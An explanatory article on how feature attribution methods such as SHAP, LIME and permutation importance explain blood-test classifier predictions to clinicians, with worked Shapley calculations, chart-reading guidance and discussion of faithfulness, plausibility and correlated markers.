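# Explaining blood-test classifiers to clinicians: which markers drive a prediction, and whether the pattern is medically sound

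## Blood-test classifiers and the reasons doctors ask for

A blood-test classifier is a computer model that takes the values on a patient's laboratory report and returns a risk score or a predicted diagnosis. Researchers have built such models for sepsis (the body's extreme, life-threatening response to an infection), cancer, anaemia and other conditions, mostly using tests that hospitals already run. These tests are cheap, and doctors rely on them heavily. Doles, Mon and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretating Normal Values and Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests* that laboratory results contribute to about 70% of clinical decisions and account for 3 to 5% of health care costs.

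A doctor who reads "sepsis risk 30%" cannot tell from the score alone whether it reflects inflammation, failing kidneys or a quirk of the hospital's records. Developers therefore usually attach an explanation, most often a bar chart that gives each measured quantity, or marker, a share of the prediction. Methods that compute these shares are called feature attribution methods, and each share is called a contribution.

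Doctors want different things from an explanation. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports interviews with 11 volunteer clinicians in the Netherlands, too few to show how common each view is. Some thought that seeing how a model decides would make its prediction more believable, give them a sense of control and provide something concrete to base a decision on. One said that a doctor can trust a device and still have to answer for a conclusion that someone or something else reached. But three of the eight who discussed trust expected it to follow automatically once a device had passed testing and certification, much as doctors trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. About half asked, unprompted, for information that contribution charts don't contain, such as which data the model was trained on and how its makers validated it.

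### What the markers measure

According to MedlinePlus' *Complete Blood Count (CBC)*, the complete blood count measures red cells, which carry oxygen; white cells, which fight infection; and platelets, which help blood to clot. It also measures haemoglobin, the iron-rich protein that carries the oxygen, and haematocrit, the share of the blood that red cells make up. Haemoglobin and haematocrit largely rise and fall together, which makes it hard for any method to divide credit for a prediction between them.

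The chemistry panel described in Merck Manuals measures 14 dissolved substances: glucose, calcium, four electrolytes, albumin, total protein, three enzymes, bilirubin, and two waste products that the kidneys clear, creatinine and urea. Creatinine comes mainly from muscle. Only the kidneys remove it, so its level rises when they work badly, according to Florida Health Finder's *Creatinine blood test*. Urea, which American laboratories report as blood urea nitrogen (BUN), forms when the body breaks down protein and is a less reliable sign of kidney function. Dehydration, heart failure and a high-protein diet all raise it, according to HealthLink BC, and liver disease can make it low regardless of kidney function, according to MedlinePlus' *BUN*.

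Doctors order two further markers separately. The liver makes C-reactive protein (CRP) in response to inflammation. According to MedlinePlus' *C-Reactive Protein (CRP) Test*, the result shows how much inflammation there is, but not its cause or where it is. Lactate dehydrogenase is a protein found in the heart, liver, kidneys, muscles, brain, lungs and blood cells. Doctors measure it mostly to check for tissue damage, according to MedlinePlus' *Lactate dehydrogenase test*, but a high value does not show which tissue is damaged.

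Few of these markers are specific to one disease, so a model that combines them may find a pattern that a doctor reading one result at a time would miss. For the same reason, an explanation can easily look sensible. C-reactive protein (CRP) rises in so many illnesses that a chart showing it as a driver of the prediction will fit almost any diagnosis of a sick patient.

### Reading a value against the patient

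The laboratory prints a reference interval, the range it treats as normal, next to each value. In the textbook procedure, as Doles and colleagues describe it, a laboratory tests at least 120 healthy people, discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of results, and keeps the middle 95%. One healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside the interval on any given test. For a panel of 20 independent tests, the chance that a healthy person has at least one "abnormal" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, though correlations between markers would lower this somewhat. Some ill people also have results inside the interval, according to MedlinePlus' *How to Understand Your Lab Results*.

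Doctors interpret a blood value in light of the patient. Doles and colleagues give the lower limit for haemoglobin as 12.0 g/dL in women and 14.0 in men, but a newborn girl at 12.0 would count as anaemic. A creatinine below the reference interval suggests little muscle rather than unusually good kidneys, and in a frail patient with little muscle, a "normal" creatinine may mask poor kidney function.

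A patient's earlier results also matter. In *Haematological setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2025) followed thousands of patients at an academic medical centre and found that each healthy adult's blood counts fluctuate around a personal level, or setpoint. Differences between people's setpoints persisted for at least 20 years, and nine setpoints together distinguished the typical healthy adult from 98% of the others. An earlier version of the study, *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2023), reported that the relative variation within one person over 20 years was 30 to 70% as large as the variation between people. The reference interval for white cells, 4.5 to 11 thousand per microlitre, is wide because it has to cover healthy people with different setpoints.

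A classifier that receives only today's haemoglobin value can't distinguish a woman who has been at 12.5 for a decade from one who was at 14.5 until last spring and may be losing blood. It will give the same prediction and the same explanation for both.

### From past patients to a risk score

Many blood-test classifiers are boosted trees. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is haemoglobin below 11? if so, is CRP above 50?) that ends in a number to add to or subtract from the patient's score. A single tree predicts poorly, so boosting builds hundreds in sequence, each trained to correct the earlier trees' errors.

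Training needs records of past patients whose outcome is known. Suppose 5% of them had sepsis. The model starts by giving everyone a risk of 5%, which is badly wrong for the patients who had sepsis and slightly wrong for the rest. The training process then chooses questions for the first tree that separate patients with large errors from patients with small ones, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to each patient's score. Each later tree is built the same way from the errors that remain. The scores are in log-odds, a scale on which a risk of 5% is −2.94. If all the trees together add 2.10 for a new patient, the total S is −0.84, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−S) converts it to a risk of 30%.

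Each step is simple, but nobody can follow the model as a whole. Creatinine may appear in a hundred trees, with different cut-offs and after different earlier splits, so its effect depends on the other values. Doctors therefore ask for a separate explanation of the prediction.

The usual measure of how well such a model works is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every patient's predicted risk leaves it unchanged. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a simple model to imitate a neural network that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The imitation nearly matched the network on average AUROC, 0.901 against 0.906, but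 reached only 0.142 against 0.224 on F1, an accuracy measure that depends on a fixed cut-off. They attribute part of the F1 gap to the imitation's outputs not being proper probabilities, which does not affect AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare a disease is. A model with an AUROC of about 0.88 can detect 80% of patients with a disease while wrongly flagging 20% of those without it. If 100 people in 10,000 have the disease, the model will flag 80 of them correctly and another 1,980 people wrongly.

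Developers normally compute the AUROC on patients held back from training, but these patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same machines and practices. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another hospital, region or period, and differences in laboratory measurement are reason enough to do it. Doles and colleagues note that emergency-department blood gas analysers give haemoglobin readings 0.5 to 1.0 g/dL higher than those of the main laboratory. A decision tree that splits on whether haemoglobin is below 12 g/dL can therefore send the same blood down different branches, depending on which machine measured it. Laboratories have standardised creatinine measurement internationally, but even there the upper and lower limits of acceptable results in proficiency testing are 35% apart.

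### One patient or the whole model

A local explanation shows why the model made a single prediction, such as a 30% risk for one patient. A global explanation shows which markers the model relies on most across all patients, and whether risk rises or falls as each one increases. *Explaining Models and Predictions*, a teaching chapter on laboratory medicine, gives both for a classifier that detects blood samples contaminated with saline from a drip. Across all samples, higher chloride goes with a higher predicted probability of contamination. For one sample that the model flagged, the main contributors according to the chart were the rise in chloride since the previous sample, the high chloride itself and a fall in calcium.

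An input's contribution to one patient's prediction may differ from its contribution for similar patients. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees that age contributed −0.22 to the prediction for a 43-year-old, and who may assume that similar patients of about that age would get a similar figure. In one of the paper's plots, age's contribution varies widely among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, because its effect in that model depends on the other inputs. The assumption would hold in a model that adds up one curve per input.

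A marker's global importance doesn't reliably show how much it matters for a particular patient. A marker can rank near the bottom of a global chart because it is irrelevant for 98% of patients, yet decide the prediction for the other 2%.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if a clinician finds it consistent with medical knowledge. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged natural language processing researchers to keep such criteria separate, and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because a yes-or-no standard may be out of reach. Wood-Doughty and colleagues use "plausible" somewhat differently. For them, an explanation can be implausible just because it is too complicated for a human to interpret, even if it is medically sound.

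Two invented cases show that an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. In the first, doctors at one hospital order lactate dehydrogenase only when they are already worried about a patient. A sepsis classifier trained there learns that any result for this marker, even a normal 160, means higher risk. The chart for a new patient therefore shows "lactate dehydrogenase 160: raises risk". Deleting the result from the input lowers the score by the amount shown, so the chart is faithful, but a doctor will rightly find it absurd. The chart has exposed a dataset artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data were produced rather than from the disease.

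In the second case, a patient has a CRP of 18 mg/dL, far above the healthy limit of about 1, and a white cell count of 19 thousand. The chart shows these two values as the main reasons for the patient's high sepsis risk score, and the doctors on the ward all agree. But when someone replaces both values with healthy ones and runs the model again, the score stays the same. It falls sharply when they replace the urea value. The chart was plausible but unfaithful, because the model was relying on urea. The doctors could not have caught this from medical knowledge alone, since the chart's explanation was medically sound.

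The second kind of failure occurs in real systems. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports tests of clinical language models, which write out their reasons in prose. In a case involving DiGeorge syndrome, a model's stated reasons included the patient's unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, but neither had driven its answer. Anatomical terms were the category of cited evidence most likely to have affected the answer, yet fewer than a third of them had any effect. Language models work quite differently from boosted trees, so these rates do not apply to a chart of blood markers.

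Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied numerical contributions in a model that predicted which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid the results of expensive tests such as brain scans, filled the gaps in five standard ways, and found that 12 to 23% of the total credit for the predictions went to the hidden tests. Language models then turned the contributions into reports. Without special instructions, the open-weight language models acknowledged the missing tests only 48% of the time. Kamalov counts credit for a missing test as unfaithful, which is debatable because the model does compute with the filled-in value. One could equally call the contributions faithful to the calculation but misleading about the patient, which is no better for the doctor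 reading them.

### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions to ask about an explanation: does it describe the model, does the model's pattern agree with medicine, and does the explanation help the clinician decide? *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), makes much the same distinctions for medical imaging, calling them fidelity, plausibility and usefulness. The tests it lists show why answering one question doesn't answer the others. An evaluator can check fidelity without a doctor, by scrambling the model's internal parameters to see whether the explanation changes, or by deleting the inputs the explanation ranks highest to see whether the prediction changes. Checking plausibility requires a comparison with what experts would point to, and checking usefulness requires clinicians to do the task with and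 without the explanation.

The second question depends on the first because a doctor can judge a model's pattern from a chart only if the chart shows that pattern. The saline chapter treats agreement with expectation as a reason to be more confident in the prediction. This assumes that the chart is faithful to the model, which agreement cannot establish.

Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before fidelity, and testing only explanations that pass both checks in trials with clinicians. This is a sensible way to save clinicians' time, but it risks discarding the most informative explanations. Their own example is an image classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the image background. An explanation that highlights the background scores badly on plausibility, even though it describes the flawed classifier correctly. The lactate dehydrogenase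 chart is a similar case, and a doctor who saw it would have good reason to ignore the score.

An explanation can fail to be useful even when the answers to the first two questions are yes. A chart may correctly show that a high CRP raised the predicted risk of sepsis, which agrees with medical textbooks, but a doctor who ordered the CRP to check for sepsis learns nothing new. An explanation may also take too long to read. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people shown one elaborate kind of explanation needed on average 140% more time to understand it and answer questions. A correct account of how a model reached its score can also make a wrong score more persuasive.

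## How a prediction is divided among blood markers

Suppose a sepsis classifier uses three markers, CRP, white cells and platelets, and gives a patient a risk of 60%. The model's average prediction is 10%, so a contribution chart divides the other 50 percentage points among the markers. In boosted trees, the effect of one marker depends on the others, so the shares can't be read off directly as they could if each marker always added a fixed amount. This patient's CRP raises the risk by 20 points if it is the only result available, but by 34 if the white cell and platelet counts are already known, and either figure could equally be called CRP's contribution.

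### Averaging over every order

Most charts use Shapley values, which average a marker's effect over all the orders in which the results could arrive. The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), the model's expected prediction when only the markers in the set S are available. (This S is not the log-odds total S in the earlier example.) Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that most models cannot run on arbitrary incomplete inputs, so software has to fill the gaps. To estimate v(CRP), one common method keeps the patient's own CRP, fills in white cell and platelet values from a few hundred other patients, runs the model on each combination, and averages the predictions.

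The invented patient has these eight values:

| Markers available | Expected risk, v(S), in % |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| CRP | 30 |
| White cells | 20 |
| Platelets | 14 |
| CRP and white cells | 50 |
| CRP and platelets | 36 |
| White cells and platelets | 26 |
| All three | 60 |

If the results arrive in the order CRP, white cells, platelets, the prediction climbs from 10 to 30, then 50, then 60. The steps are 20 points for CRP, 20 for white cells and 10 for platelets. In the reverse order the prediction goes from 10 to 14, 26 and 60, and CRP's step is 34. Three markers can arrive in six orders:

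| Order of arrival | CRP | White cells | Platelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, white cells, platelets | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| CRP, platelets, white cells | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| White cells, CRP, platelets | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| White cells, platelets, CRP | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| Platelets, CRP, white cells | 22 | 24 | 4 |
| Platelets, white cells, CRP | 34 | 12 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 26.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to 50, the gap between 10 and 60.

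The standard formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of marker i, and M is the number of markers. The sum Σ runs over every set S of markers that leaves out marker i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of markers in S. S ∪ {i} is S with marker i added, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding marker i. An exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all M! orders in which exactly the markers in S come before marker i. With three markers, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other markers, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. CRP's contribution is therefore 1/3 × 20 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 22 + 1/3 × 34 = 26.7.

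CRP's 26.7 points can also be split into the points it adds alone and its share of the extra points that appear when it is combined with other markers. CRP alone adds 20 points and white cells alone add 10, but together they add 40, so the pair produces an extra 10. CRP and platelets together produce an extra 2, and another 2 appear only when all three results are included. The Shapley value splits each extra equally among the markers involved, so CRP gets 20 + 10/2 + 2/2 + 2/3 ≈ 26.7.

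### The rules behind the division

Lloyd Shapley published this solution in 1953, in *A Value for n-Person Games*, as a way to work out what each player should expect to gain from a game in which players cooperate. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists the three conditions that Shapley imposed and notes that only one formula satisfies them. Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, present them as four rules, and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea to machine learning in 2010. Applied to a blood panel, the rules are:

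- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average one, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: if two markers change the prediction equally whatever other results are available, they receive equal contributions.
- Null player: a marker that never changes the expected prediction, whatever other results are available, receives zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of several smaller models, a marker's contribution is the sum of its contributions to each. A boosted-tree model is a sum of this kind, with one small model per tree.

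Lundberg and Lee gave the approach its current name, SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all described a prediction as a baseline plus one number per input. They proved that only Shapley values, within that family of methods, have all three of the following properties. The first is efficiency under another name. The second is that a missing input gets no credit. The third, consistency, means that an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

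Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found that popular methods are inconsistent: they can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. The paper's first toy model predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. With equal numbers of patients for each combination of symptoms, the average prediction is 20, which leaves 60 points to divide between the two symptoms of a patient who has both. Shapley values give 30 to each. An older method, due to Saabas, follows only the order in which the tree tests the symptoms, and gives fever 20 and cough 40. The second toy model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree tests cough first instead of fever. Cough now matters more, and its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35, but its share under the older method drops from 40 to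 25.

The same team showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points as they saw fit. The most common answer was an equal split. This only mildly supports calling the rules fair, because the participants were not clinicians and the tree had just two questions.

The uniqueness proof establishes that there is only one way to divide v(S) once v(S) has been defined. Filling in the absent markers differently, or using a different baseline population, changes that definition and gives different contributions that obey all the same rules. The choice of definition matters most when markers rise and fall together, as haemoglobin and haematocrit do.

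### From three markers to thirty

Three markers require eight values of v(S), a chemistry panel of 14 substances requires 16,384, and 30 markers require more than a billion. Each value is an average over many runs of the model. Software that works with any model therefore samples only some of the sets and gives an approximate answer.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in the 2018 paper, avoids this for models made of trees. The additivity rule lets it explain one tree at a time and add up the results. When a marker is absent, it follows both branches of any split on that marker. Suppose a tree splits on whether CRP is above 50, and 10% of the training patients went down the "yes" branch. When CRP is absent, TreeSHAP gives that branch's result a weight of 10% and the other's a weight of 90%, so it needs no borrowed patients. It also goes through each tree once, rather than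 once for every set of markers, keeping track of what proportion of the sets of each size would lead to each end point, or leaf.

The direct method takes time proportional to the number of trees, times the number of leaves per tree, times 2^M. TreeSHAP replaces 2^M with the square of the tree's depth. For 100 inputs and trees ten questions deep, this reduces the factor from a 31-digit number to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The follow-up paper, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), estimated that a sampling method would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce the basic explanations for a single kidney dataset. With TreeSHAP, researchers can explain the prediction for every patient in a dataset, which the summary charts described below require.

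The values that the 2019 paper calls exact are exact only for a v(S) built from the branch proportions stored in the trees. Repeating the calculation gives identical numbers, but Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this version of the calculation, which they call path-dependent, can give different explanations for equivalent trees. They also report that it is the most widely used version because it is fast.

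Their new method is faster still. If every other marker has the same probability p of being available, CRP has some average effect on the prediction at each p. Averaging that effect over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives CRP's Shapley value. Eight well-chosen values of p were enough to calculate this average to full computer precision. On an ordinary processor, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on 12 benchmark models. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, has merged the code, and the SHAP package uses XGBoost's calculation internally.

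### A local imitation and a shuffling test

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, doesn't start from a total to divide. It imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text and images, but the steps carry over to a blood panel:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient's results.
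2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real patient, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few markers to the classifier's answers, counting the close copies most.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that doctors would use such a list to decide whether to accept the prediction. They also saw it as a way to catch errors, such as a model's use of patient ID numbers to predict a diagnosis.

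They acknowledged that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the patient, no simple sum may describe it faithfully, and suggested reporting how well the sum fits. This matters for boosted trees, whose output changes in steps at cut-offs. In a narrow neighbourhood, all the copies may fall on the same step, so CRP appears to have no effect. A wider neighbourhood includes the next step, and CRP appears important. The user chooses σ, which sets the neighbourhood's width.

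Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's fitted numbers are the Shapley values if the copies differ only in which markers are available and the fit weights each set S by (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C(M, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size. With 14 markers, each set that contains one marker, or all but one, gets 924 times the weight of each set of seven, because these sets isolate the effect of a single marker. The method built on this result, Kernel SHAP, works for any classifier but relies on sampling. With LIME's own weights, which its inventors chose by rule of thumb, the numbers may not add up to the prediction or may lack consistency.

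Permutation importance ranks the markers for a whole model but does not explain individual predictions. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* first scores the trained model on patients whose outcomes are known. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85. The procedure then shuffles the CRP values among the patients and scores the model again. If the AUROC averages 0.79 over several shuffles, CRP's importance is 0.85 − 0.79 = 0.06. In general, the importance of marker j is s − (1/K) Σ sₖⱼ, where s is the original score, K is the number of shuffles and sₖⱼ is the score after shuffle k of marker j.

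A marker's measured importance depends on the choice of score. In scikit-learn's example model of diabetes progression, a patient's sex is important under two scores but not under a third. With AUROC, a marker that makes the predicted risks more accurate without changing the order of the patients has zero importance. Two markers that carry the same information can also both look unimportant, because the model can still use one when the other is scrambled.

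Tree software often reports another global ranking, based on how much each marker's splits improved the fit during training. According to the scikit-learn documentation, this measure favours inputs with many possible values over those with few, so it would inflate the rank of a platelet count relative to a yes-or-no input such as sex. The measure can also rank a marker highly when the model has memorised noise in the training data. Permutation importance avoids that problem if the analyst computes it on patients held back from training.

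### Three numbers for one marker

SHAP, LIME and permutation importance can give different results for the same marker, even in a simple model. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for every mg/dL of CRP, and the average CRP among the baseline patients is 3. If the inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP contribution as the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient with a CRP of 18 gets 0.1 × (18 − 3) = 1.5, and a patient with a CRP of 3 gets zero. LIME, fitted to the raw values, returns 0.1 for both patients because the slope is the same everywhere. Permutation importance returns a single figure for CRP that depends on how widely CRP varies among the patients and how well it predicts their outcomes.

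SHAP measures how far a marker moved this patient's prediction from the baseline, LIME measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the patient's marker values, and permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the marker. Only permutation importance uses the true outcomes. If a classifier relies heavily on a marker unrelated to the disease, SHAP will correctly show large contributions for it, but shuffling its values among patients will not reduce accuracy and may even improve it.

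The methods can disagree badly in practice. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) compared the rankings that all three gave for a diabetes model. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The paper concludes that the methods capture different aspects of relevance. This is true by definition, but it probably isn't the full explanation for such a low correlation, because all three would produce much the same ranking in a well-fitted additive model with independent inputs on similar scales. Interactions, correlated inputs and sampling noise could each have made the rankings differ, and the correlation alone doesn't show which did.

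Researchers who explain their models usually use SHAP. The review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026) found that 22 studies, about a third of its total, used a dedicated explanation method. Of these, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. Explanation methods were less common in studies of kidney-disease models. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found an explicit method in only 16 of 169 such studies, and seven of those 16 used SHAP.

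*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) recommends supplementing SHAP with LIME and permutation importance to confirm that an explanation is robust. Running all three takes little computation and can reveal unexpected results. But because the methods measure different things, a disagreement between them does not show that any one is wrong.

### Reading the charts

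A waterfall plot explains one prediction. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the bottom with the expected output, and each row moves the value right (red) or left (blue) until it reaches the patient's prediction. Grey text beside each marker's name gives the patient's value for that marker. By default, the chart shows ten rows, one of which combines the smallest contributions. For the invented patient, the chart would start at 10 and move to 16.7 with platelets, 33.3 with white cells, and 60 with CRP.

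The chart's intermediate totals can differ from what the model would predict using only the markers added so far. With only the platelet and white cell counts available, the model's expected risk is 26%, but the chart shows 33.3%. Without the CRP result, the risk would therefore have been 34 points lower, not 26.7 points lower as a doctor might infer from "CRP +26.7". The two figures agree only when a marker acts independently of the others. The chart also doesn't show what would happen if the patient's CRP returned to normal, because treating CRP as "absent" means averaging over other patients' values, many of which may be abnormal.

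In an example from SHAP's guide, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance. This looks absurd, and that person's waterfall plot can't explain it. A plot of everyone's capital gains shows that small gains lower the predicted chance more than having no gains does. The guide doesn't explain why, since that would take a closer look at the data.

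The direction of the bars depends on which outcome the software treats as positive. The code in *Explaining Models and Predictions*, the teaching chapter on saline contamination, multiplies every contribution by −1 before plotting, which reverses the bars.

A summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, has a row for each marker and a dot in each row for every patient. The dot's horizontal position is the marker's contribution for that patient, and its colour shows the marker's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many patients have similar contributions. If the red dots lie on the right and the blue dots on the left, higher values raise the prediction. Grey dots are patients with no result for that marker, so a cluster of grey dots on one side means that a missing result itself affects the score. The rows run from the largest average contribution, ignoring signs, to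 the smallest.

Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot in 2018 for a model of 20-year mortality, trained on 9,932 participants in a US health survey. Age was the most important input. Systolic blood pressure made a large difference only for the minority in whom it was high, who appeared as a long thin tail of dots to the right. Most of the rare, large effects raised the predicted risk of death, and no extreme measurement could lower it by as much. A bar chart of averages, the other common global display, hides these tails.

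Laboratory studies use the plot in the same way. In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sepsis classifiers for intensive-care patients with different chronic illnesses. Red cell distribution width (how much the red cells vary in size), age and magnesium often appear near the top of their plots. Wu and colleagues caution that the directions in the plots describe the fitted models, not changes in biological risk.

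A dependence plot, which some software calls a scatter plot, shows how a single marker's contribution to the prediction changes with its value. Each dot is a patient, with the marker's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. If the dots rise and then level off, higher values beyond that point no longer add to the predicted risk. If patients with the same value have very different contributions, the marker is interacting with another input, and colouring the dots by a second input can show which one. In the 2018 mortality model, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues advise checking how many patients are in each part of the plot, since a striking bend may be based on only a few.

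Some software can also separate a marker's own effect from its interactions with other markers. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues applied this to a model that predicted which of 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease would progress to kidney failure within four years. A high white cell count raised the predicted risk more in patients whose urea was also high. They linked this to the idea that inflammation and high urea together speed up the loss of kidney function. A waterfall or bar chart would not have shown this pattern, because both include the interaction in each marker's total. An additive curve model, which gives each marker one readable risk curve, would show it only if its developers included a term for the pair.

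### Log-odds are not percentage points

The contributions for the invented patient were in percentage points of risk, but those in real charts for boosted trees usually aren't. According to the documentation for SHAP's tree explainer, the default output for XGBoost classifiers is in log-odds, the scale on which the trees' outputs are added. The same log-odds contribution can change risk by very different amounts, depending on the starting risk. A contribution of +1 raises a risk of 5% to 12.5%, 50% to 73%, or 90% to 96%.

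Small log-odds contributions are easier to mistake for changes in probability than large ones. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues explained one breast-cancer model on both scales, and the average contribution of the most important input was 0.26 in probability and 3.81 in log-odds. The 3.81 is clearly not a probability, because it is greater than 1. But a doctor could easily read a contribution of 0.2 as 20 percentage points, when in log-odds it raises a risk of 5% to about 6% and can never change any risk by more than 5 points.

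The scale also affects whether two markers seem to reinforce each other. In percentage points, the invented patient's CRP and white cells added 20 and 10 separately but 40 together. Converting the same predictions to log-odds gives 1.35 and 0.81 separately and 2.20 together, so the extra effect almost disappears. (Software would average the log-odds directly instead of converting averaged risks, so its figures would differ somewhat.) Both scales are valid, but percentage points are closer to what a doctor needs to know, while log-odds often give a simpler picture of how the model combines its inputs.

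The units of the contributions depend on the type of model and the settings. With SHAP's defaults, a random forest from the scikit-learn library produces contributions in probability and an XGBoost model produces them in log-odds, although the charts look alike. Developers can also get contributions in probability from XGBoost, but only if they supply a set of background patients, which the fast path-dependent method doesn't use. If the chart's axis is unlabeled, a negative starting value indicates log-odds, since a probability can't be negative.

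## What a list of contributions cannot establish

For the same model and patient, changing how the software fills in missing results or choosing different comparison patients can alter the size of a marker's contribution, and sometimes its sign.

### Two markers with the same information

Suppose that a classifier uses haemoglobin but not haematocrit and, for simplicity, that either value determines the other exactly. The average prediction is 10% and an anaemic patient's is 30%, so there are 20 percentage points to divide among the markers. Haematocrit's share depends on what the software does when it treats haemoglobin as missing.

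The software can fill in a missing haemoglobin value from other patients chosen at random. Knowing the haematocrit then doesn't change the expected prediction, so haemoglobin gets all 20 points whichever result is added first. If the software instead uses only patients with the same haematocrit, whose haemoglobin is equally low, haematocrit alone raises the expected prediction to 30%. The first result added then gets all 20 points, and averaging over the two orders gives each result 10.

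| How the software fills in a missing marker | v(haemoglobin) | v(haematocrit) | v(both) | Haemoglobin's contribution | Haematocrit's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| From the known marker | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Researchers call the first convention interventional, or marginal, and the second conditional, or observational. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which the markers in a blood panel are not.

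Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither convention is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because an input the model ignores always gets zero. Conditional values spread credit over every input that carries the same information, regardless of which one the model uses, which makes them true to the data.

They tested each claim on a task where they could check the answer. To test the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by contribution, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much further than following the conditional ranking. To test the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a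 drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a sparse model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. With this model, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking. A different model, which shares weight among correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

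Both conventions have drawbacks. Borrowing at random creates impossible patients, such as one with a haematocrit of 24% and a haemoglobin of 15 g/dL. This is harmless if the model doesn't use haematocrit. If it uses both markers, its output for such a patient is close to arbitrary, because the training data included no one like that. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the artificial cases for a pair of correlated inputs, and some lie well outside the range of the real data. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), this can also make correlated inputs look more important than they are.

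Conditional values avoid testing the model on impossible patients, but they give credit to markers the model does not use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a two-input case much like the haemoglobin example and finds the conditional answer misleading. Conditional values are also hard to compute, because the software has to estimate how every possible set of known markers predicts the rest. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the true relationship is usually unknown.

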